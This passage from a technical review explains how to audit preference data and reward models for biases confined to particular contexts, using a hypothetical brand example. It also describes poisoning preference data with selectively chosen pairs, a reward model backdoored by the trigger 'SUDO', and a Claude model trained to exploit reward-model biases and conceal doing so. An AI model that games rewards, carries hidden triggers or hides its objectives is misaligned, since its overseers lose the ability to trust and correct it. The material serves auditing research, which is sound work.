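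Each judge's preference looked similar in English and Turkish, so Ballı took it to be independent of language. But the answers in both sets averaged about two words. The English ones came from a benchmark with short answers. A software setting had cut off the Turkish ones, because the program that wrote them shared a five-token limit with the program that collected one-letter verdicts. Dividing the answers by length gave these rates of choosing the bulleted version:

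| Judge | English, 1–2 words | Turkish, 1–2 words | Turkish, 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM | 90% | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek preferred no bullets in short answers but strongly preferred them in long ones. An equal mixture of the short English and long Turkish answers would have put its preference for bullets at 52.5%, which looks like no preference. GLM's preference weakened as answers got longer, and Gemini's stayed the same.

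The changes in DeepSeek and GLM are far too large to be chance, but length may not be the only cause. Gemini wrote the long answers, which were all in Turkish, and DeepSeek wrote the short Turkish ones. The two versions also always appeared in the same order, so part of each rate may reflect a preference for the first or second position. The case concerns judges in an experiment, not a dataset that trained a deployed model, but it shows that a preference can reverse along a dimension that the first analysis left out.

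The same project shows how a difference between strata can be false. GLM chose the correct answer over a wrong one 96% of the time in English but only 64% of the time in Turkish. The gap appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. Ballı read the Turkish items and found that most of the "wrong answers" were fragments of polite openings, the Turkish for "of course" followed by half a word. After the limit that had cut these answers short was fixed, GLM scored 100%.

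Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items in each condition before computing anything. If 30% of a stratum's items are faulty, reading 15 gives a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. If 5% are faulty, even reading 20 gives only a 64% chance, so this check finds gross failures but can miss subtle ones.

### Is the difference a fault?

Once an auditor has confirmed that Tarrowby wins 75% of travel comparisons and 50% of others, travellers might still be better off with answers that name the bag. More labels from the same annotators can't settle this, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved. They give each annotator k a bias θ_k towards answers with a feature, so the chance that the annotator prefers A to B is

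$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \theta_k (f_A - f_B)\big),$$

where r is an answer's real quality and f is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If every answer with the feature were better by an amount c, and every annotator's bias were smaller by c, all the probabilities would stay the same. The labels can therefore reveal that one annotator favours Tarrowby more than another, but not how much of their shared preference the brand deserves. That information has to come from outside the labels.

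One outside source is a fresh set of labels from people the auditor trusts. These labelers have no connection with the original vendor and don't know which feature is under suspicion. They judge a random sample of the flagged informative pairs, with the order of the answers shuffled. The rate at which they prefer Tarrowby estimates q(travel), the win rate that quality would justify. With 200 pairs, the estimate is accurate to within about 7 points, which is enough to tell 50% from 75%.

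AI judges are a cheap but doubtful substitute. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI evaluators preferred sycophantic answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested three open models as judges. All three agreed with crowdworkers 4 to 7 points more often than with experts, and swapping the order of the answers reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items.

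A reward model can learn to reward a brand name that merely accompanies better advice, and fresh labels can't separate the brand's effect from the advice's. Minimal edits separate them by adding or removing the brand and changing nothing else. A brand name is easy to delete by hand. For features such as tone or structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

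Together, the two checks distinguish the main explanations. The table assumes that the original labels gave Tarrowby 75% of travel comparisons.

| Tarrowby's win rate in fresh labels on the original pairs | Its win rate on minimal edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | About 50% | The original annotators favoured the brand |
| About 75% | About 50% | Better answers happened to name the brand |
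| About 75% | About 75% | Naming the bag helps travellers |
| About 50% | About 75% | Naming the bag helps, but the answers that did so were otherwise worse, and the original annotators overrated them |

Only in the third case can the auditor safely leave the labels alone.

New annotators still need to know what counts as a better answer, so the auditor should write a standard for the context before they start. For travel questions, the standard might be that naming a product improves an answer only if the user asked for one or the answer explains why that product fits. People can then debate the rule openly instead of each applying their own.

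A large audit at Meta used a standard of this kind to test whether preference data rewards flattery (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so an AI grader first labelled each user claim as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or one of three other types. It then scored how far each answer agreed. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

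The team took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. This margin was +10.6 points in Helpful and Harmless, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 in Community Alignment. When the team divided the pairs by type of claim and subject, the margins ranged from −7.7 to +23.4. The highest came from Arena users' invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, a group that had a margin of −2.3 in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, Arena's margin was +14.2. Only the +23.4 is evidence of a fault under the standard, without which both Arena figures would look like a preference for agreement.

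The team reported groups with more than 100 comparisons, and some of these differences could be chance. At 100 comparisons, with about the same share of ties as the rest of Arena, the standard error would be 6.5 points. The +23.4 margin would clearly differ from zero, but it would be only 2.3 standard errors above Arena's overall margin, not enough to be significant after correcting for dozens of groups. The −7.7 margin from Community Alignment could be chance. Larger groups would make both estimates more precise.

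### What public datasets allow

Anyone can stratify a public dataset by topic or language by reading the prompts, but stratifying by annotator is rarely possible. In PRISM, one participant judges each conversation, so no two people compare the same answers. Jha notes that the HelpSteer2 dataset comes with combined scores and no annotator identities. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), however, uses HelpSteer2's separate judgements, three to five per pair, to classify the reasons annotators disagree.

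MultiPref is an exception. Four people judged each of its 10,461 pairs, two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). All 227 annotators have identifiers. Because several people judged the same two answers, an auditor can compare annotators without wondering whether one had better answers to choose from.

Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Yet both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models that wrote the answers. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have concluded that it didn't matter which group they hired. The comparison doesn't show that either group was biased, since experts may notice errors that crowdworkers miss. It also doesn't tie the disagreement to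 a feature.

The identifiers also allow estimates for each person. *RE-PO* (2025) used them to estimate how reliable each annotator was, and found a reliable majority and a smaller group whose labels deserved less weight. Ferrara and colleagues instead estimated how much each annotator leaned towards a given feature. In a test with 60 simulated annotators with preset biases, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.95 for one feature and 0.98 for another.

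Real annotators supply less data than such an estimate needs. After removing ties, MultiPref has 30,847 judgements, or about 136 per person. If a quarter of those were informative about some feature, each annotator would have 34, and a test of all 227 people could reliably find only biases of about 39 points or more. Dividing each person's labels by topic as well would leave almost no labels in each group. Comparing all the experts with all the crowdworkers is much more practical, and could find a difference as small as about 3 points if the labels were independent.

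Identifiers are also of little use if different people never judge the same pairs. Ferrara and colleagues showed that annotators' biases can be compared only if shared informative pairs link the annotators, directly or through other annotators. Vendors who each label different topics can therefore be compared only if the developer also sends every vendor the same few hundred pairs. The developer would then hold estimates of individual workers' biases, which Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating as personal data.

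## How can unknown contexts be found in the data?

An auditor looking for a context-gated bias may not know which feature annotators favour or in which context they favour it. The stratified audit in the previous section required someone to have already thought of Tarrowby and recorded each prompt's topic. An auditor who suspects the brand but doesn't know that the bias appears in travel prompts must search for contexts. One who has no specific suspicion must search for features as well.

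Searching for the feature and the context together loses less statistical power than the number of tests suggests. Suppose an auditor checks 32 features in each of 9,920 contexts, which makes 317,440 tests. The Bonferroni threshold rises to a z-score of about 5.2, still well below the 15.8 for Tarrowby's travel pairs. In a context with 250 informative pairs, the smallest shift the audit could reliably find would be 19 points, compared with 14 when testing one feature in 200 strata. Choosing which features and contexts to test is harder, because the audit will miss a biased combination if the search doesn't include it.

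### Searching for the context

Clustering is the simplest approach. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm such as k-means then places a chosen number of centres among the prompts, assigns each prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The auditor treats each cluster as a stratum.

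Using too few clusters can hide a bias. Suppose a bias covers only 100 informative pairs, of which Tarrowby wins 75. If those pairs fall in an otherwise unbiased cluster of 2,500, the cluster's win rate is 51% and its z-score is 1.0. In a cluster of their own, their z-score is 5.0, which passes the threshold of 3.9 for testing 500 clusters. Clustering can also miss a context if the embeddings don't capture what defines it. It will probably separate travel from cooking, but it won't separate one contractor's labels from another's if both worked on the same topics.

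SliceFinder and SliceLine, two tools for debugging classifiers, instead search combinations of recorded attributes, such as "written in English and labelled by vendor B". They look for groups of examples, called slices, in which a model's average error is unusually high. To look for a gated bias, an auditor could replace the error with 1 when the Tarrowby answer wins and 0 when it loses. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 slices that use one attribute, 760 that use two and 9,120 that use three, for the total of 9,920 above. The search doesn't have to examine them all, because if a slice contains too few pairs, so does every narrower slice inside it.

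Domino, a method from 2022, combines the two ideas. It clusters examples by their embeddings and by the errors a model makes on them, so the examples in a cluster tend to share both a subject and a fault. It then generates a description of each cluster. Domino identified 36% of 1,235 faults planted in classifiers to test it, which included groups of examples with unusually noisy labels.

A decision tree builds up a context one attribute at a time. At each step it tries every available way of dividing the pairs in two, and keeps the division whose sides differ most clearly in their win rates. One measure of that difference is

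$$z = \frac{|w_L - w_R|}{\sqrt{w(1-w)\left(\frac{1}{n_L} + \frac{1}{n_R}\right)}},$$

where w_L and w_R are the win rates on the two sides, n_L and n_R are the numbers of pairs, and w is the win rate before the split.

Suppose the auditor sets aside a random half of Tarrowby's 50,000 informative pairs and grows a tree on the other 25,000. Nobody has recorded an attribute called "travel". Software has only noted simple facts about each prompt, such as whether it names a place or mentions a length of time. The 500 travel questions in this half happen to be the ones that do both, like the question about a week in Lisbon. Ignoring chance variation, the first step looks like this:

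| Possible split | Win rate if yes | Win rate if no | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a place | 55% of 2,500 | 50% of 22,500 | 4.7 |
| Mentions a length of time | 52.5% of 5,000 | 50% of 20,000 | 3.2 |
| Has more than 50 words | 50.5% of 12,500 | 50.5% of 12,500 | 0 |

The tree splits on place names, then tests the remaining attributes again on the 2,500 prompts that name a place. Tarrowby wins 75% of the 500 that also mention a length of time and 50% of the other 2,000, a difference with a z-score of 10.1. No other split shows a difference, so the tree stops there. This isolates the travel questions without anyone suggesting travel, and the resulting description ("names a place and mentions a length of time") is easy to check by reading a few prompts.

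A tree can miss a context if each attribute shows no effect on its own, for example because opposite biases cancel unless both attributes are considered together. An exhaustive slice search avoids this because it tests the combinations directly. A causal forest averages many trees grown on random parts of the data to estimate an effect for every prompt. Statisticians developed causal forests to find out which people benefit from a treatment, which here would be naming the brand. The forest's estimates are steadier than a single tree's, but it doesn't provide a simple rule that describes the context.

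### Why the search needs a second half

The auditor held back half of the pairs because a search over thousands of contexts will always find some that look biased. Suppose annotators had no preference about Tarrowby, and the auditor searched 10,000 independent slices of 250 pairs each. The highest win rate would be about 62%, with an ordinary 95% interval from 56% to 68%. In new data, the expected win rate for the same slice would be 50%.

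A Bonferroni correction can handle a fixed list of slices. It is harder to apply to a tree or to Domino because they choose contexts after looking at the labels, which makes the effective number of tests hard to count. A correction also doesn't fix the exaggerated estimate. The slice with the highest win rate usually ranks first partly by luck, even when it contains a real bias.

The auditor can solve this by choosing the context with one half of the data and measuring the effect in the other. Statisticians call a tree "honest" if its splits are chosen with one set of examples and its effects are estimated with another. In the second half of the Tarrowby data, the brand should win about 375 of 500 travel pairs, for a z-score of 11.2. The auditor has to correct only for the number of contexts tested in that half. For five contexts, the z-score threshold would be about 2.6.

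Splitting the data reduces power only slightly when there are few candidates to test. If a context has 250 informative pairs, about 125 will be in the second half. With five candidates, that is enough to reliably confirm a shift of about 15 points, compared with 14 points when testing 200 known strata on all the data. But the context must first be found in the first half, and the search may miss a bias of that size.

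Pairs that share a prompt should stay in the same half, because otherwise a quirk of one prompt could appear in both halves and be mistaken for a replicated bias. If the auditor wants to know whether the bias would recur with new annotators, each annotator's labels should stay together too. Clusters built from prompts alone don't need a split, because the labels weren't used to form them. But a split is needed if the auditor tries several clusterings and reports the one with the most striking result.

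### Searching for the feature

*What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, describes the most developed method for finding features nobody has thought of. The method has three steps.

First, an embedding model converts both answers into lists of numbers, and the method subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns to summarise this difference with 32 numbers, only about four of which are nonzero for a typical pair, and to rebuild the difference from the summary. Because so few can be nonzero, each number tends to represent one recognisable feature on which the answers differ, such as "refuses the request". The number is positive if answer A has more of the feature and negative if B does. A standard sparse autoencoder does not allow negative values, and Movva and colleagues found that it learned many features twice, once for each answer.

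Second, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. The team generates five descriptions this way. Another model then uses each description to mark 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the description whose marks best match the autoencoder's values. If even that match is not significant, they discard the feature. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features.

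Neither step uses the preference labels, so a feature is listed because answers differ on it, whether or not annotators cared about it. This lets a developer check what a dataset could measure before paying anyone to label it. In PRISM, for example, 21 models wrote the answers, which differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers under instructions to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

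The labels enter in the third step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here, z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and β_j is the effect of feature j when the answers are equally long.

To see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features captured, the team measured AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a pair that A won than to one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. On five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model averaged 0.766. The features averaged 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. Their share of the reward model's improvement ranged from 30% on Helpful and Harmless to 93% on Chatbot Arena.

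The descriptions also partly matched annotators' own reasons. In 5,000 comparisons where annotators had explained their choice, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the most predictive features understandable and 41 of them helpful. In an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles. Of its top 50 principles, 28 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 43 of the top 50 features from the autoencoders. It also missed the most worrying preference in the Arena data, which concerned refusals.

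Refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. The team read the pairs with the strongest values and found that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that users had chosen the harmful alternative. In Helpful and Harmless (also known as HH-RLHF), annotators had the opposite preference, and complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points.

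The team then swapped the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature. They trained reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier. Accuracy on its safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the original data had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other questions stayed within the margin of error. The same swaps also changed Arena's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

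### One coefficient for every prompt

The refusal result is close to a context-gated bias, and the method found it without using the prompts. This worked because models mostly refuse requests that seem harmful, so a refusal reveals the context. A brand name or a list can appear in an answer to almost anything, so it doesn't reveal the context in the same way. The regression has only one coefficient per feature, so its coefficient for Tarrowby would show only the tiny overall effect.

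The paper's closest thing to an analysis by prompt is in an appendix, which compares predictions from the answers' embeddings alone, from prompts and answers together, and from answers with added prompt-answer interaction terms. The average AUCs were 0.717, 0.722 and 0.726, so on average the prompt hardly seemed to matter. On Helpful and Harmless, however, the interaction terms raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The prompts in that dataset usually indicate which of two criteria the annotators applied. This gain would be expected if the value of a feature depended on the prompt, but it doesn't show which features or prompts were responsible.

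The interaction terms are essential for finding a gate. The order of the two answers is random, so knowing that a question is about travel doesn't help to predict whether A or B won. It helps only in combination with knowing which answer named Tarrowby. A regression that can find a gate therefore needs the product of the two, as in the earlier test for travel, but with one such term for every cluster of prompts:

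$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \alpha + \beta_j z_j + \sum_k \delta_{jk}\,(z_j \times c_k) + \gamma \ell,$$

where c_k is 1 if the prompt belongs to cluster k and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ_jk is the extra effect of feature j in that cluster. With Tarrowby coded as in the earlier test, it would again be about 1.10 for travel questions.

Movva and colleagues already use this form of test to compare groups of annotators. In the Community Alignment dataset, the effect of writing in paragraphs instead of lists varied with annotators' age, gender and education, and the effect of mentioning sustainability varied with their country and politics. An auditor could run the same test on clusters of prompts instead of groups of people.

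The team also estimated how much each feature's effect varied between annotators. Most annotators disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them, and giving each annotator a personal coefficient for that feature improved the AUC by up to 1.1%. The same calculation could measure variation between clusters of prompts, but it would understate a bias confined to very few clusters. If one of 50 equal clusters had an effect of 1.10 and the others had none, the standard deviation would be only 0.15, so the auditor would have to look at the estimate for each cluster.

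Even with interaction terms, the method might never list Tarrowby as a feature. An autoencoder with 32 features has to cover all the ways in which answers differ, so it may leave out a brand that appears in a tiny share of them. More features would help. On Community Alignment, 128 features gave 72 that were distinct and well described, compared with 24 from the usual 32. The team also removed non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their analysis couldn't have found a bias that appeared only in those contexts.

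### Different cues in different subsets

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for features that a language model can express as code. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that the code matches the pattern's description. Software then runs the code on every example and tests whether the pattern predicts the label. Patterns that pass are tested again on a held-out 30% of the data.

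They ran this search separately on each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2. The table gives one pattern from each. The odds ratio compares the odds of the outcome for answers with and without the pattern.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
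| Mathematics | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | A bulleted list with fewer than ten words | Chosen | 4.4 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | None | None |

A search of the combined data could have missed some of these patterns or averaged them with opposite ones. Formatting, for instance, seems to count against an answer in Focus and in favour of it in Factuality. But the study didn't test the same patterns in every subset, and comparing significance alone can mislead, as in the earlier example of flights and ferries. Some differences are also legitimate preferences, since an apology often accompanies a refusal and refusing is often the right response to a safety question.

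One pattern in the Safety subset included its own context. It matched answers that contained a refusal phrase and came from a prompt about personal information. Its odds ratio was 161, but this estimate is very imprecise because all the matching answers in the held-back data were chosen ones. The pattern still shows that a single line of code can describe both a feature and its gate. A similar line could check for "flight" in the prompt and "Tarrowby" in the answer.

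The model has to propose that line first, and it may never receive enough Tarrowby answers to do so. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that their method can't detect biases of topic or style, because code of this kind can't define them. The code would have to approximate a topic such as travel with a list of words.

The method has done well at rediscovering known patterns. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, it found that words like "never" predict contradiction. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, it found words for six of the eight demographic groups the dataset's creators tracked, missing only men and women. But trained models didn't use every pattern. Of the ten selected from the sentence dataset, one model used nine and another used six.

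### When the bias is everywhere and faint

All of these searches depend on a bias being strong somewhere in the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied preference data in which an unwanted influence is instead spread thinly over many ordinary-looking pairs.

They built it with a technique called Logit-Linear Selection. They started with 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public preference collection, and a hidden system prompt, such as one telling a model to agree with the user no matter what. For each pair, they calculated how much the hidden prompt s increased a small model's preference for the chosen answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻:

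$$\left[\log P(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log P(y^- \mid x, s)\right] - \left[\log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x)\right].$$

After adjusting for length, they kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest scores. The hidden prompt appears nowhere in these pairs, and earlier research had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to it. Yet models trained on them with DPO became more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random pairs. Models trained on a second set, selected with a prompt about an evil AI, gave more harmful answers.

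The influence in this data comes from the choice of pairs; nobody changed a label to create it. Fresh annotators, like those in the previous section's check, could therefore agree with every label without revealing the influence.

Dividing such data by context makes the influence harder to see, unlike Tarrowby's bias, which becomes easier to see. If the influence had an overall z-score of 5 on some measure and were spread evenly over 200 equal strata, each stratum's expected z-score would be 5/√200, or about 0.35. An auditor would also struggle to find a suitable measure, because the influence doesn't correspond to any one word or format that people can count.

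The team's detection method, SALVE, uses a language model to combine the faint evidence from all the pairs. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts 256 lists of numbers where the system prompt would normally go, then trains those numbers so that the model fits the preference data as well as possible. SALVE then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. Since the first attempt is often generic, SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, generating 64 candidates in each round and keeping the four that best fit a sample of the data.

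The idea has some theoretical support. If a model writes answers under a hidden prompt, no other prompt can fit unlimited data from that model better than the hidden one, and the team proved a related result for preference data. In a simpler experiment, a model told to love a particular animal wrote only sequences of numbers. SALVE recovered a prompt naming the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did.

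The team ran SALVE on the preference data three times for each of five models. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would teach, and another AI judged whether any guess was right. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. One prompt began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". Prompts recovered from random pairs almost never led to a correct guess, so false alarms were rare. But the prompts also contained invented details, including a digression about carbohydrates, and a real auditor wouldn't know which of the three runs to trust.

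SALVE could in principle find a gated bias too, since a system prompt can include an instruction like "recommend Tarrowby to travellers", but dilution would be an obstacle. When Hu and colleagues mixed the animal data with unrelated numbers, SALVE stopped identifying the animal at about the level of dilution where training on the mixture stopped affecting a model's preferences. They warn that one recovered prompt may describe only a dataset's most noticeable effects. They suggest, among other things, dividing the data and recovering a separate prompt for each part, which would amount to a stratified audit that doesn't need a list of features.

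### Tests with planted biases

The most direct test of these methods would be to plant a bias in one context of a preference dataset, hide its location, and see whether a search finds both the feature and the context. None of the three studies of language data above reports such a test. Movva and colleagues analysed real preferences whose full explanation nobody knows. Ravuru and Srivastava checked their method against patterns that other researchers had already found, and used the existing subsets of RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues planted influences but spread them across topics. The faults planted to test Domino were confined to particular groups, but they were in classifiers, not in preferences between pairs of answers.

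A good test would vary the size of the context and the strength of the bias, and include contexts that don't match any recorded attribute. It would also need a bias that aggregate statistics miss, unlike the one in Hahm and colleagues' "can you" dataset.

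## What does testing the trained model add?

A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, so an auditor can test it on comparisons that nobody has labelled. The auditor can therefore examine a context with almost no training data as easily as a common one. The scores show what the model learned from the labels, but they only partly predict what a policy trained on those scores will write.

### The crossed test

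The auditor writes one answer in two versions that differ only in the feature. A reward model then scores both versions under a prompt inside the suspected context and under a similar prompt outside it. For Tarrowby, the answer might recommend "a medium backpack with padded straps" or "a medium Tarrowby backpack with padded straps". Either version suits a user who asks which bag to take to Lisbon and a user who asks which bag to buy for school. A reward model with the travel bias might give these scores:

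| Prompt | Version with the brand | Version without it | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bag should I take to Lisbon for a week? | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Which bag should I buy for school? | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

The result of the crossed test is the difference between the two gaps:

$$D = \big[r(x_{\text{in}}, y_1) - r(x_{\text{in}}, y_0)\big] - \big[r(x_{\text{out}}, y_1) - r(x_{\text{out}}, y_0)\big],$$

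where y₁ is the version with the feature, y₀ is the version without it, and x_in and x_out are the prompts inside and outside the context. Here, D is 1.1. Naming the brand multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 3.3 on the travel question and by 1.1 on the school question.

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. The gap between the two travel scores and the lower school scores is therefore meaningless, and the first subtraction removes it. The second subtraction removes any effect the edit has under both prompts, such as a generally higher score for brand names or for one extra word. D is the reward model's counterpart of γ, the interaction coefficient that a stratified audit estimates from labels.

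A single D might reflect one prompt's odd wording, so the auditor repeats the test. If 100 matched pairs of prompts gave an average D of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error would be 0.15 and the z-score 7.3.

The test needs no preference labels because the model's scores show directly what it rewards. This helps most in rare contexts. If Welsh prompts supply 50 of a dataset's 50,000 informative pairs, an audit of the labels can reliably find only a shift of about 20 points or more, even if it tests nothing else. But to test the model, the auditor can write 1,000 new Welsh prompts. The model could well have learned something from those 50 pairs, since about 100 one-sided pairs were enough to create a clear preference in the list experiment described earlier.

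Without labels, however, the test can't show whether a preference is justified. A large D for technical language might only mean that the model adapts its answers to doctors. The matched prompts should therefore be ones where people would rank the two answers the same way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) likewise defines a reward model as unstable if it reverses its ranking of two answers after a change that would not alter people's ranking.

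The most extreme case in that paper is a reward model whose training data someone has poisoned so that a trigger word in the prompt reverses its preferences. In one example, the question is which US state grows the most peaches, and the model correctly prefers "California". Adding "SUDO" to the question makes it prefer "Georgia", although neither answer has changed. A crossed test with and without the trigger would reveal this, but only if an auditor thought to try that word.

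The test also can't cover a context that doesn't show up in the prompt, such as which contractor supplied a label, but a reward model can't limit a bias to such a context either.

Results from different reward models must be put on a common scale before they can be compared. Hahm and colleagues scored the same kind of matched answers with several public models, and the standard deviation of the scores was 9.39 for one model and 0.04 for another. For each model, an auditor can divide D by the standard deviation of that model's scores, or report how often the version with the feature scores higher.

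DPO produces no separate reward model, but the auditor can recover an implicit reward from the policy. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the reward gap. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where better answers tended to mention "AI", this implicit reward favoured the "AI" version in 74.4% of matched pairs, almost as often as the separate reward model did.

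### Prompts that switch preferences on and off

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to a prompt can change what a model prefers when there is no right answer. Five language models chose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities. Each set had about 200 items, and every item appeared in two pairs. The models saw each pair in both orders under 50 versions of the question, such as which one they preferred, favoured or would choose.

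Some preferences were strong overall, such as the one for larger numbers, which the models chose 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. But the strength of a preference, and sometimes its direction, depended on the wording of the question. When asked which item it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet, which makes some sense because "first" can refer to order. A plain request to identify the preferred option also produced unusual results, which the researchers could not explain.

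The wording of the question also affected how consistently a model chose. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team looked for the single ranking of the numbers that agreed best with a model's choices. Only 0.2% of choices contradicted that ranking under the "put first" question, compared with a third when the team asked which number the model "personally" preferred.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's win rates varied between wordings by more than chance would explain for all 21 preferences examined. In a broader analysis of 14 combinations of model and item type, wording had a significant effect in 12. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash's choices of numbers and names. Wording accounted for only 1% to 20% of the total variation.

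Blumer and colleagues also used minimal pairs, which held the other features as constant as possible. A regression fitted to the ordinary comparisons predicted the win rates in these pairs with an average error of about 5 percentage points for numbers and 8 for names. Raw win rates were misleading for multiples of ten, which won 37% to 52% of the ordinary comparisons but 81% to 85% of the minimal pairs. Other features had probably masked the preference, since a number that ends in zero tends to have a low digit sum and most of the models favoured high digit sums.

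The researchers tested language models making choices, not reward models assigning scores, and varied the question's wording rather than its topic. The results still matter for a crossed test, because an auditor who used one travel prompt and one school prompt could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of travel. Each context therefore needs many phrasings. The results also suggest a source of context-gated bias in data labelled by AI. If a developer changed the judge's instructions between two batches, the same model could label them according to different preferences.

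### Automated searches for biases

The crossed test requires a feature to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to propose candidate biases and refine them over several rounds. Their method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing and answers with invented content. The paper also provides evidence that refining candidates over several rounds works better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

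He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices and checked the explanations by experiment. Given a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, the explainer names behaviours that might account for the difference. Another model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The team then trained the explainer further on pairs of passing and failing explanations.

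On one reward model, 48% of the best trained explainer's proposals passed both checks, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The trained explainer is clearly better than guessing, but about half of its plausible explanations failed at least one check, so an auditor who only asked a language model why one answer scored higher would often get a wrong reason.

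From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, the team identified six candidate biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, adding neighbouring topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. All six could appear in answers to almost any prompt. A search of 50 pairs isn't suited to finding a gated bias, because a context that makes up 2% of prompts would supply one pair on average, and none about a third of the time.

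An auditor could adapt these searches to gated biases by running a separate search on each cluster of prompts, or by asking the language model to propose a condition along with each feature and then checking the combination with a crossed test. None of the six biases in *RewardExplainer* or the two reported for Skywork-V2-8B came with such a condition.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so a bias in the reward model may come from that language model rather than from the preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for biases. Three of them came from the same training pipeline but started from different language models. If only one of those three shows a bias, its starting language model is a more likely source than the preference labels.

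### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest practical test of how well auditors find behaviours that depend on the prompt. In this experiment at Anthropic, the researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

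Many of the biases applied only to one kind of prompt. For example, reward models supposedly favoured recipes with chocolate, Python code with an unidiomatic naming style, and health advice that did not recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers first trained the model on invented articles, papers and memos that described the biases as real. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them and kept the other five out of this stage. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

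To measure the result, they divided the number of answers that exploited a bias by the number in which it could have applied:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{answers in which the bias was applied}}{\text{answers in which it was applicable}}.$$

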